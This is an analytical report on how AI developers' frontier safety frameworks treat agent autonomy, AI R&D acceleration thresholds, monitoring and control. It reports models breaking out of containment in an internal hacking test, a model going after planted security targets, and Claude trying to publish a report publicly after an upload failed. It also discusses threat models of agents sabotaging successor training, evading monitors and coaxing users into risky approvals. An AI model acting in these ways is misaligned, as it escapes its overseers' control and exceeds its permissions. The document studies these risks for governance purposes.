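Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If DeepMind is right, a company can automate a lot of programming without making its models improve much faster.

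The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR estimated that scores on this index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

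METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research, as Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. A hiring spree or a single research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR also saw no significant bottleneck to further progress.

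Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them around 12 times as productive. People often misjudge such gains, but even if the model only made them four times as productive, productivity would have risen much more than the pace of progress. Anthropic's threshold distinguishes between the two.

METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from them using AI as an assistant. This is good evidence for tracking self-improvement separately from general autonomy. Progress roughly doubled at a company that had reported no fully autonomous research two months earlier, so an evaluator waiting for full autonomy would probably have missed the speedup.

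OpenAI's experience that summer is evidence against this view. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company described limited internal use of a model it had trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests without having a threshold for long-range autonomy, which might suggest that it doesn't need one. But without a threshold, the pause depended on people at OpenAI noticing the failures and choosing to act.

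### Do the thresholds trigger too late?

A benchmark measures a finished model, so by the time scores start rising faster, the research behind them is over. Anthropic said in the November 2 version of its stock market prospectus that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

Anthropic's estimates also came very close to the threshold. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. From the private version of that assessment, METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

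On November 10, Anthropic announced in another version of the prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

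Anthropic's November decision is the best reply to the objection about lateness, because the company acted on a forecast. Its policy covers acceleration that the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's lagging indicator. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would produce about three new generations of models while it waited three months to see whether the pace would last. But OpenAI can also use its leading indicator, and its framework requires extra safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical.

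OpenAI's High threshold should come much earlier. A generally harsh critique from 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, accepts that models below High aren't frightening in this respect. It objects more to what happens at High, where OpenAI requires security controls but no safeguards against a misaligned model. This seems a serious gap, because a model that speeds up AI research does much of its work inside the company, where it could influence its successors, and protecting it from theft wouldn't help with that.

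### Who decides that a company has crossed the line?

The companies make these decisions themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. Outside evaluators test a model if OpenAI thinks the deployment warrants it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

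Outsiders can test a public model for knowledge of viruses or skill at hacking, but they have much less evidence about self-improvement, because that evidence is mostly inside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of publicly released models alone could be read as one jump in otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models.

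A company that judges itself might also change its thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects developers to act on an obviously risky model that technically does not cross one. Anthropic's 2024 decision to downgrade its self-replication threshold to a checkpoint gives the first prediction some support.

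Anthropic has recently behaved better than this objection would lead us to expect. It gave METR extensive access to internal data, METR publicly disagreed with it, and a few days later Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also found that the company's February report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

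But readers still have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and it is awkward that the evidence for crossing this threshold is also commercially valuable. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its November decision on.

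Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can also request a review. Unless it does, the requirement depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about the model. The November decision didn't identify which future models Anthropic had in mind, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies yet. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

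## The view that autonomy matters because it makes other capabilities more dangerous

Some people think autonomy matters because it makes other capabilities more dangerous. They want evaluators to consider it when assessing hacking, biology or AI research, but see no need for a separate autonomy threshold. They mostly use "autonomy" to mean the ability to complete a long series of actions without direction. Some of the policies and laws that reflect this view also consider how closely people supervise the system, which concerns what it is permitted to do rather than what it is able to do.

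The three developers that once had an autonomy threshold now all treat autonomy this way, at least in part.

### A worked example

Suppose a criminal group wants to break into company networks, and each break-in takes 20 steps. (All the numbers here are invented.) If an agent completes each step with probability p, and a single failure ruins the attempt, it completes all 20 steps with probability p^20. At 95% reliability per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. The same improvement matters much more in longer operations, raising the success rate over 100 steps from 0.6% to 37%.

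The group has ten members who each work eight hours a day. If someone has to supervise each attempt for a whole working day, the group can make ten attempts a day. If an attempt needs only ten minutes of someone's attention, the group can make 480. If it needs none, the only limit is computing power, and the group can afford enough for 1,000 attempts a day.

| Supervision per attempt | Attempts per day | Successes at 95% per step | Successes at 99% per step |
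|---|---|---|---|
| A full working day | 10 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| Ten minutes | 480 | 172 | 393 |
| None | 1,000 | 358 | 818 |

Removing the supervisor multiplies the number of successes by 100, compared with 2.3 for better reliability. Supervisors would presumably fix some of the agent's mistakes, but even if they fixed all of them, the group would have only ten successes a day, while the less reliable agent working alone would have 358.

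Most of the increase comes before the agent is fully autonomous. An agent that needs ten minutes of help is almost half as useful to the group as one that needs none, so a threshold that covers only agents needing no human involvement could miss a lot of the danger.

But on this view, autonomy adds danger only when the agent has other dangerous capabilities. If the agent can't do one of the 20 steps, such as getting past a login page, every number of successes in the table becomes zero. If the 20 steps are for filing an expense report, each success is a filed expense report, which is harmless. This is the main reason for putting hacking on the list of dangerous capabilities and leaving autonomy off it.

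This calculation simplifies real operations. An agent that notices a failed step may be able to try it again, and one retry per step would raise the 95% agent's overall success rate from 36% to 95%. But failed break-ins alert defenders, and a thousand copies of one model may all get stuck at the same obstacle. The multiplying effect is also weaker in biology, where laboratory equipment and materials limit the number of attempts.

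### Agency as a "cross-cutting" capability

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states this view most directly. Version 3.1, published in April, calls agency a "cross-cutting" capability, along with tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. Google expects to evaluate these abilities when it assesses other risks. The framework sets capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and stealth and situational awareness, but none for autonomy.

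Google tries to test a model with suitable scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent) and enough computing power to approximate the systems people are likely to build with it. A hacking test run this way measures a combination of hacking skill and the ability to act over many steps, so the model's agency affects the result.

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, already called agency cross-cutting, though it also had a separate Autonomy domain. Version 2.0, which Google DeepMind (2025) adopted on February 4, 2025, removed that domain and kept the word "autonomy" only in the names of two levels, one for cyberattacks and one for AI research. The company's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), did not list the removal among its key updates. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from that September,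 again called agency cross-cutting and had no autonomy domain. By version 3.1, the level names no longer included "autonomy".

Google also changed what its cyber levels require. In 2024, a model reached the "Cyber autonomy" level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations. In 2025, it had to make such attacks drastically cheaper, for example by fully automating them. The 2026 version has a single cyber level, for models that help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. These changes make sense if autonomy is a multiplier, because attackers benefit from cheaper attacks even if a person still has to do ten minutes of work.

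The removal left a gap, because no level in version 3.1 specifically covers self-replication. The closest one covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google can't rule out them significantly undermining human control. But a model might be able to rent servers without being stealthy. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research group, also criticized this level in a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer found the definition notably vague and could not tell which tests would show that a model had reached it.

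### OpenAI's "without human intervention"

OpenAI includes autonomy in its definitions of other dangerous capabilities. A model can reach the Critical level in biology if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a dangerous agent "without human intervention". It can also reach that level without autonomy, by enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat. The High level does not require autonomy, only that the model can give novices meaningful help with known threats.

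Autonomy matters more in cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. This would cover the agent in the example that needs ten minutes of help. A model reaches Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
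- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI doesn't track long-range autonomy, but its framework calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model has it and is also at High or Critical in a tracked area. For a model at High in biology, OpenAI would ordinarily concentrate on stopping malicious users. If the model also had long-range autonomy, the company would also have to identify ways the model could cause the same harm by itself, show how well its safeguards would prevent this, and estimate the remaining risk.

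One argument OpenAI accepts in such a report is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, including harmful ones. Once its model is a capable agent, a company can't use this argument and has to show instead that the model reliably behaves well, that people or other AI systems would catch it if it didn't, or that it lacks the access to do damage. OpenAI therefore needs different evidence of safety for a more autonomous model, even if the model is no better at biology.

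This rule doesn't firmly commit OpenAI to the report, which it lists only as a "potential response". The condition is also partly circular, because OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy already requires the ability to carry out a High-level threat. A model that is poor at everything OpenAI tracks would hardly ever meet that definition, however long it could work alone.

OpenAI is most concerned about long-range autonomy combined with hacking. A model with both might get around the company's isolation and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to manage. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, even if no one has found that the model has long-range autonomy.

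### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's Astra model reached one of these thresholds, a Critical rating in cybersecurity. On August 7, when OpenAI had only preliminary results, it was already expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and described its evidence.

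Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

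In expert-led assessments, Astra then attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

This is strong evidence that Astra is good at hacking, but the evidence that it works "without human intervention" is weaker. OpenAI did not explain how much the experts contributed in the assessments they led. It also summarized the threshold as attacking many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which would allow some guidance. The difference between some guidance and none probably matters little in practice, because an agent that needs only occasional help can already attack on a large scale.

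OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This was less strict than the halt its framework requires at the Critical level, unless the company had already specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it apparently had not done so by the time Astra reached that level.

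OpenAI's safeguards had to address both malicious users and unauthorized actions by Astra itself. To test for unauthorized actions, the company gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the test covered one kind of temptation, inspired by one incident.

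OpenAI had also monitored all its own use of Astra with tools since August 7, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If an automated system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted staff, who had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

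Similar monitoring of customers could interrupt long-running tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action before the agent could continue, while a task running through the developer API would stop. So a threshold for hacking led to limits on autonomous work in general, which suggests that a company can restrict autonomy without a threshold for it.

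However, OpenAI was responding to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, as well as to the threshold. The company attributed its two-week pause in some training to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. It might well have added much of the monitoring even if Astra had stayed at High.

### Autonomy combined with access and deception

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" requires much less autonomy than OpenAI's Critical thresholds. A system must have moderate autonomy, some capacity for subterfuge, extensive access and people who rely on it heavily. Together, these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold applies to what the system could do if something directed it toward that goal, even if the developer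 has seen no sign that it would.

Anthropic is mainly concerned, for now, about AI systems inside large AI companies. A programming agent there could change how its successor is trained and then tamper with the evidence of the change. With the right passwords, it might need to work alone for only a few hours, rather than months. This is a good reason for evaluations to require only moderate autonomy before treating a system with extensive access as dangerous.

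Here autonomy is one of several necessary conditions, so a company could get below the threshold by removing the system's access, without changing the model's abilities. Anthropic therefore calls the entries in its table capability "or usage" thresholds.

If its systems meet the threshold, Anthropic plans to describe their capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its regular risk reports, but it doesn't have to stop anything. It recommends that every leading developer also make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument could rest mostly on what the models can't do. Later, a developer would probably need to restrict what each system can reach, review the code it writes, monitor its behavior and find evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

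OpenAI combines autonomy with deception in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it complies with new laws. The framework sorts models into three tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | Ability to do long or complex work | Ability to deceive or evade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not at an expert's level | Deceives in narrow situations when heavily prompted |
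| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection in many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works autonomously for extended periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

Long unsupervised work explicitly appears only in the third tier, alongside exceptional skill and stealth. OpenAI gives no rule for a model that could run a project for months but couldn't hide anything. It may still add one, since it says the tiers are exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. It is reasonable to worry most about the combination of autonomy, skill and stealth, because people can more easily stop an agent whose actions they can see, provided they are watching and can act in time.

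### Autonomy in two laws

California's Senate Bill 53 includes autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers the risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
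- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item depends on whether anyone was overseeing the model, not on how long it can work alone. An agent that nobody is watching meets this condition however skilled it is. If a criminal closely directs a model through a cyberattack, the attack falls outside the item, even if it does the same damage as an unsupervised one. This goes further than treating autonomy as a multiplier. In the worked example, close supervision reduces the number of attacks but doesn't make any of them harmless.

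The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to the multiplier view. AI companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code groups the possible sources of risk they should consider into capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly what this report calls permission). It lists the ability to operate autonomously as a capability, alongside hacking and self-replication. It also lists the degree of autonomy a model has in use under affordances, as an example of the level of human oversight.

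The Code separates what a model can do alone from what people let it do alone, while SB 53 mentions only the absence of oversight. But the Code doesn't set a threshold for either kind of autonomy. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It treats autonomy as something that may contribute to them. Each company defines its own risk tiers under the Code, and OpenAI has defined three for loss of control.

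### What if every listed capability is low?

One objection is that if autonomy is treated only as a multiplier of other dangers, with no threshold of its own, it may never trigger any safeguards. Under Google's framework, a model is acceptable for further development and deployment if it reaches none of the listed levels, on the grounds that such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The framework would therefore not require safeguards for the autonomy of a model that could work unsupervised for months but was mediocre at hacking, biology, manipulation, AI research and evading oversight.

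Defenders of the view can reply that this is the right result, since a large multiplier doesn't matter if there is nothing dangerous to multiply. But a low level of skill isn't zero. If a crude scam works once in a thousand tries, and agents can make a million attempts a day, it will have a thousand victims a day. (These numbers are invented too.)

Evaluators could deal with this by estimating the harm from the whole operation. Google's cyber level refers to expected harm, which ought to include the number of attacks as well as the chance that each succeeds. However, it concerns help with high-impact attacks, so a million petty frauds might not count. Many tests also report only how often a model succeeds per attempt. They leave out the number of attempts, which is what autonomy changes most in the worked example. None of the three companies' policies gives a figure for how much autonomy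 raises any other risk.

Greater autonomy can also lead a developer to test a model again, even if the autonomy doesn't directly require safeguards. OpenAI's framework covers any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, including important agents that only its own staff use. Google checks new versions of a model for significant gains in general performance and may then reassess the listed risks. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. These rules give the companies a chance to notice a problem, but retesting a model's hacking and biology skills won't help much if the danger comes from something else.

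The objection matters less for the most advanced models, because they no longer fall below every threshold for other dangerous capabilities. Since February 2026, OpenAI has released models that it treats as High in cybersecurity, so they already meet one of the conditions for a misalignment report. The objection is stronger for a model trained mainly for long stretches of ordinary office work, which could be a very capable agent and still fall below every threshold for hacking or biology. Whether that is a serious gap depends on how much harm an agent can do with ordinary skills.

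## The view that autonomy is a permission people grant, not a capability

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, and that evaluators should assess it separately from what the model can do. A company can make a highly capable model ask for approval before running each command, or let a weak model do a simple job unsupervised for a month. On this view, autonomy is a kind of permission, and it doesn't belong on a list of dangerous capabilities because people can change it without changing the model.

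Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day with nobody checking it, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice has low autonomy and high agency. Both are matters of permission, and a company can adjust either one. A company worried about its server agent can take away the password to the backups, or make the agent ask before using it.

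### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what the user does while the agent works. The user is whoever makes the request, possibly another AI agent. The table applies their levels to the server-maintenance agent when a disk fills up. The model and the passwords are the same in every row.

| Level | User's role | How they share the work | What happens when the disk fills up |
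|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | An engineer decides to clear some space and asks the agent for a command, which it runs once the engineer accepts it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time | The agent looks for large files while the engineer decides which backups to keep |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes | The agent plans the cleanup, asks which backups matter and then does the work |
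| 4 | Approver | The user only signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | The agent clears temporary files by itself but asks before deleting a backup |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch | The agent deletes whatever it judges best, and an engineer can read about it afterward |

When the engineers switch off approvals and go home, the agent is at level 4 if it can stop at a risky step and wait until morning for an answer. It is at level 5 if it has no way to ask, even if someone reads the logs all night. The levels describe the agent's design, so an approver who accepts everything without looking still counts as an approver, which seriously limits the levels' usefulness for judging danger.

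Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing fully autonomous agents at all. Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they make exceptions for sealed-off environments and for work so complicated that a user's help would make the result worse.

They also criticize company thresholds that depend on whether an agent can complete a task alone. Suppose one agent can earn money unaided, while another fails unless its user clicks "approve" once. Such a threshold would catch only the first agent, although the two are about equally risky if the user is willing to click.

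### Certificates and assisted evaluations

Feng and colleagues want an outside body, such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at, for example, level 3 and no higher. The outside body would run private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a digital certificate. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. This would help people combine agents sensibly, since a team of level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents would be hard to steer.

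Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. If the engineers connected the server agent to a new database, its developer would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change might need only a quick review. This rule is sensible because new access can matter as much as a new model. But companies change their agents' tools constantly, so someone would have to do a lot of reviews.

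To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI stands by to help. The tester sets a pass mark and first has the agent do the tasks alone. If the agent falls short, the helper approves or rejects its actions in the next round, gives advice in the round after that, and keeps getting more involved until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level. For example, if the pass mark were 90% and the server agent completed 70% of its jobs alone, 80% with approvals and 93% with advice, it would be a level 3 agent.

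This test doesn't separate permission from skill. The agent may have needed advice because its developer designed it to ask, or because the model couldn't manage without it. A better model would probably reach a higher level even if the developer changed nothing else.

### Capability and power

Morris and colleagues had already separated capability from autonomy in 2023, when they proposed "levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for grading progress in AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their separate scale for autonomy, which includes AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert. These are the AI's roles, so a "consultant" is a system that contributes only when someone calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues' consultant is the user. Morris and colleagues expected greater capability to make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people could still choose a lower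 level.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a procedure for ExxonMobil, where they work. A reviewer first grades what an agent can do, from C1 to C5. The grade caps the freedom the agent may have, from A1 to A5, so a C3 agent can have A3 at most. The reviewer then looks for a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company should redesign the application before deploying it. Much depends on whether people can undo the agent's mistakes. They can usually reverse a change to a code repository, but not a command to an industrial chemical process.

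Zheng and colleagues compare this to how employees often need approval for things they could do alone. The cap is only a rule, so a careless company can still give a poor agent more freedom than it can handle.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar distinction to loss of control in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe the fear in two steps, in which greater capability gives AI systems more power and more power leads to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume that such systems will get power, so they concentrate on aligning them with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather intervene at the first step, by keeping capable systems from getting that much power.

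Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come from ordinary engineering. Under "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires, so the server agent might have a password that lets it restart programs but not delete backups. A "circuit breaker" could stop the agent automatically if it deleted more than a set number of files. Narayanan and Kapoor have less faith in requiring a person to approve every action, because they expect the person either to approve actions without checking them or to lose out to a competitor who skips the approval step.

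### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how long Claude worked in Claude Code sessions before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and at least 45 minutes in early January 2026, though that threshold then fell somewhat. METR estimated that one Claude model from that period could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Human task time and Claude's working time aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic uses the gap as part of its evidence that users restrict their agents more than they need to.

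The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. This supports the permission view a little, but users may also need a few weeks to discover what a new model can do.

Other data suggest that people tend to hand over more work as agents get better at it, even though a company can set permission and capability independently. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

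People also keep some kinds of decisions for themselves. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, with a typical figure of about five for novices and twelve for experts, so how much an agent does between prompts depends a lot on who is using it.

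In the February study's sample of actions by customers' agents, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so the 73% is probably too high. People were also involved in fewer of the actions on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

Experienced users who turn on automatic approval may still be watching the agent, but people who approve each action don't seem to check very carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Users look harder at plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval.

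Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

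The testers had no project of their own to lose, so engineers at work might be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. But the result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about rubber-stamping, and it is plausible that someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands won't read the next one closely.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Anyone who had been approving each action and accepted the new default got a more autonomous agent, even if the model was the same, which shows that autonomy can change without a change in capability. An agent in auto mode rarely involves its user, so it is at about level 4 of Feng and colleagues' levels. But those levels are based on the user's role, so they don't record that another AI system reviews the agent's actions.

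A company, rather than a user, can decide how much autonomy an agent has by default. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that, apart from constant permission requests, they relied on AI guardrails that users couldn't always control.

### Assessing deployments as well as models

If autonomy is a permission, evaluators have to look at deployments to assess it. For the server agent, they would find out which accounts it can use, which commands need approval, who receives the alerts and how quickly that person could stop the agent. They would repeat this whenever the agent's access changed, even if the model stayed the same. *Defining AI Agents* points out that most current evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which leave all of this out.

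Evaluators would also have to check that the permissions work. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a company can have an approval step that catches very little. A company could test its own by adding a few fake dangerous requests to the approval queue and counting how many its engineers refuse.

An agent can also stay within its access and still do something its user never wanted. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Automated review may help. A model reviewed 18 scripted actions for the user study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) and referred ten to the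 user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. Real agents will probably overreach in less obvious ways.

Anthropic's February study likewise concluded that tests before release can't fully show how autonomous an agent will be in use, and recommended monitoring agents after release. It advised against requiring people to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

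But a developer can see only part of what its customers do. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session and can't tell whether someone at the customer's company reviews the work later. Nobody can inspect thousands of deployments as thoroughly as a developer can test one model before release. Testing the model gives at least some idea of the worst that any of those deployments could do.

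### Models with public weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, connect it to tools and let it act without human approval. The developer doesn't set the permissions and can't take the model back. An autonomy certificate wouldn't help much, because people who use the model for crimes such as ransomware attacks wouldn't apply for one.

People who hold the permission view can reply that whoever runs the model still grants the permission, and that outsiders control much of what the agent needs. A cloud company can refuse to rent it servers, and a bank can freeze the account it uses. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defenses against misuse have to be outside the model, because a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful.

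This is a good argument for building such defenses, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to publish a model's weights. The developer can't take back published weights, and should assume that somebody will give the model every permission they can. How much harm the model could then do depends on its abilities, including how long it can work alone, and on defenses the developer doesn't control. Developers who accept the permission view therefore still need to test these models' capabilities before release.

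### Agents that exceed their limits

An agent that breaks out of its restrictions, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, has autonomy that nobody granted. Feng and colleagues also describe possible failures that are harder to notice. A level 4 agent might misjudge which actions are important enough to need approval. A misaligned agent might exploit a user's inattention by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions.

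Their certificates would partly address this, because the developer would have to show that the agent stays at or below its level, and the outside body would test that claim before issuing the certificate. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on restricting what the agent can reach, monitoring it and designing systems that fail safely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They are confident partly because they don't expect AI systems to be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply to their original essay, disputes that control without alignment is enough.

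The July breakout is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism, because OpenAI, a leading AI company, failed to contain models whose hacking skills it was deliberately testing. It also happened in an internal test, so assessing customers' deployments wouldn't have prevented it. A defender could fairly answer that the isolation was faulty and that OpenAI can fix it. But whether a restriction holds depends partly on how good the agent is at getting around it, so one that contained last year's model might not contain the next.

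Evaluators therefore need to test whether models can break out of restricted environments and avoid monitoring. These are capabilities, but they differ from the ability to work alone for a long time. An agent could do a month of unsupervised bookkeeping and still be bad at escaping from a sealed-off machine. Someone who sees autonomy as a permission can accept a threshold for the ability to escape without counting autonomy as a dangerous capability.

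## Can autonomy be measured apart from general skill?

A threshold for autonomy needs a test that measures something the developer's other tests miss. If a model's score for working alone just rises with its general skill, a threshold on that score is really a threshold on general skill, and every capable model would eventually cross it, including the harmless ones.

A separate measure of autonomy matters most to people who think autonomy is dangerous in its own right, because they want a separate threshold for it. Those who think it multiplies other dangers can mostly manage without one, since a realistic hacking test already rewards a model for persisting. If autonomy means what a model is permitted to do, evaluators can look it up. It is harder to measure as an ability, meaning how well a model can carry out long work without direction.

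### How the time horizon works

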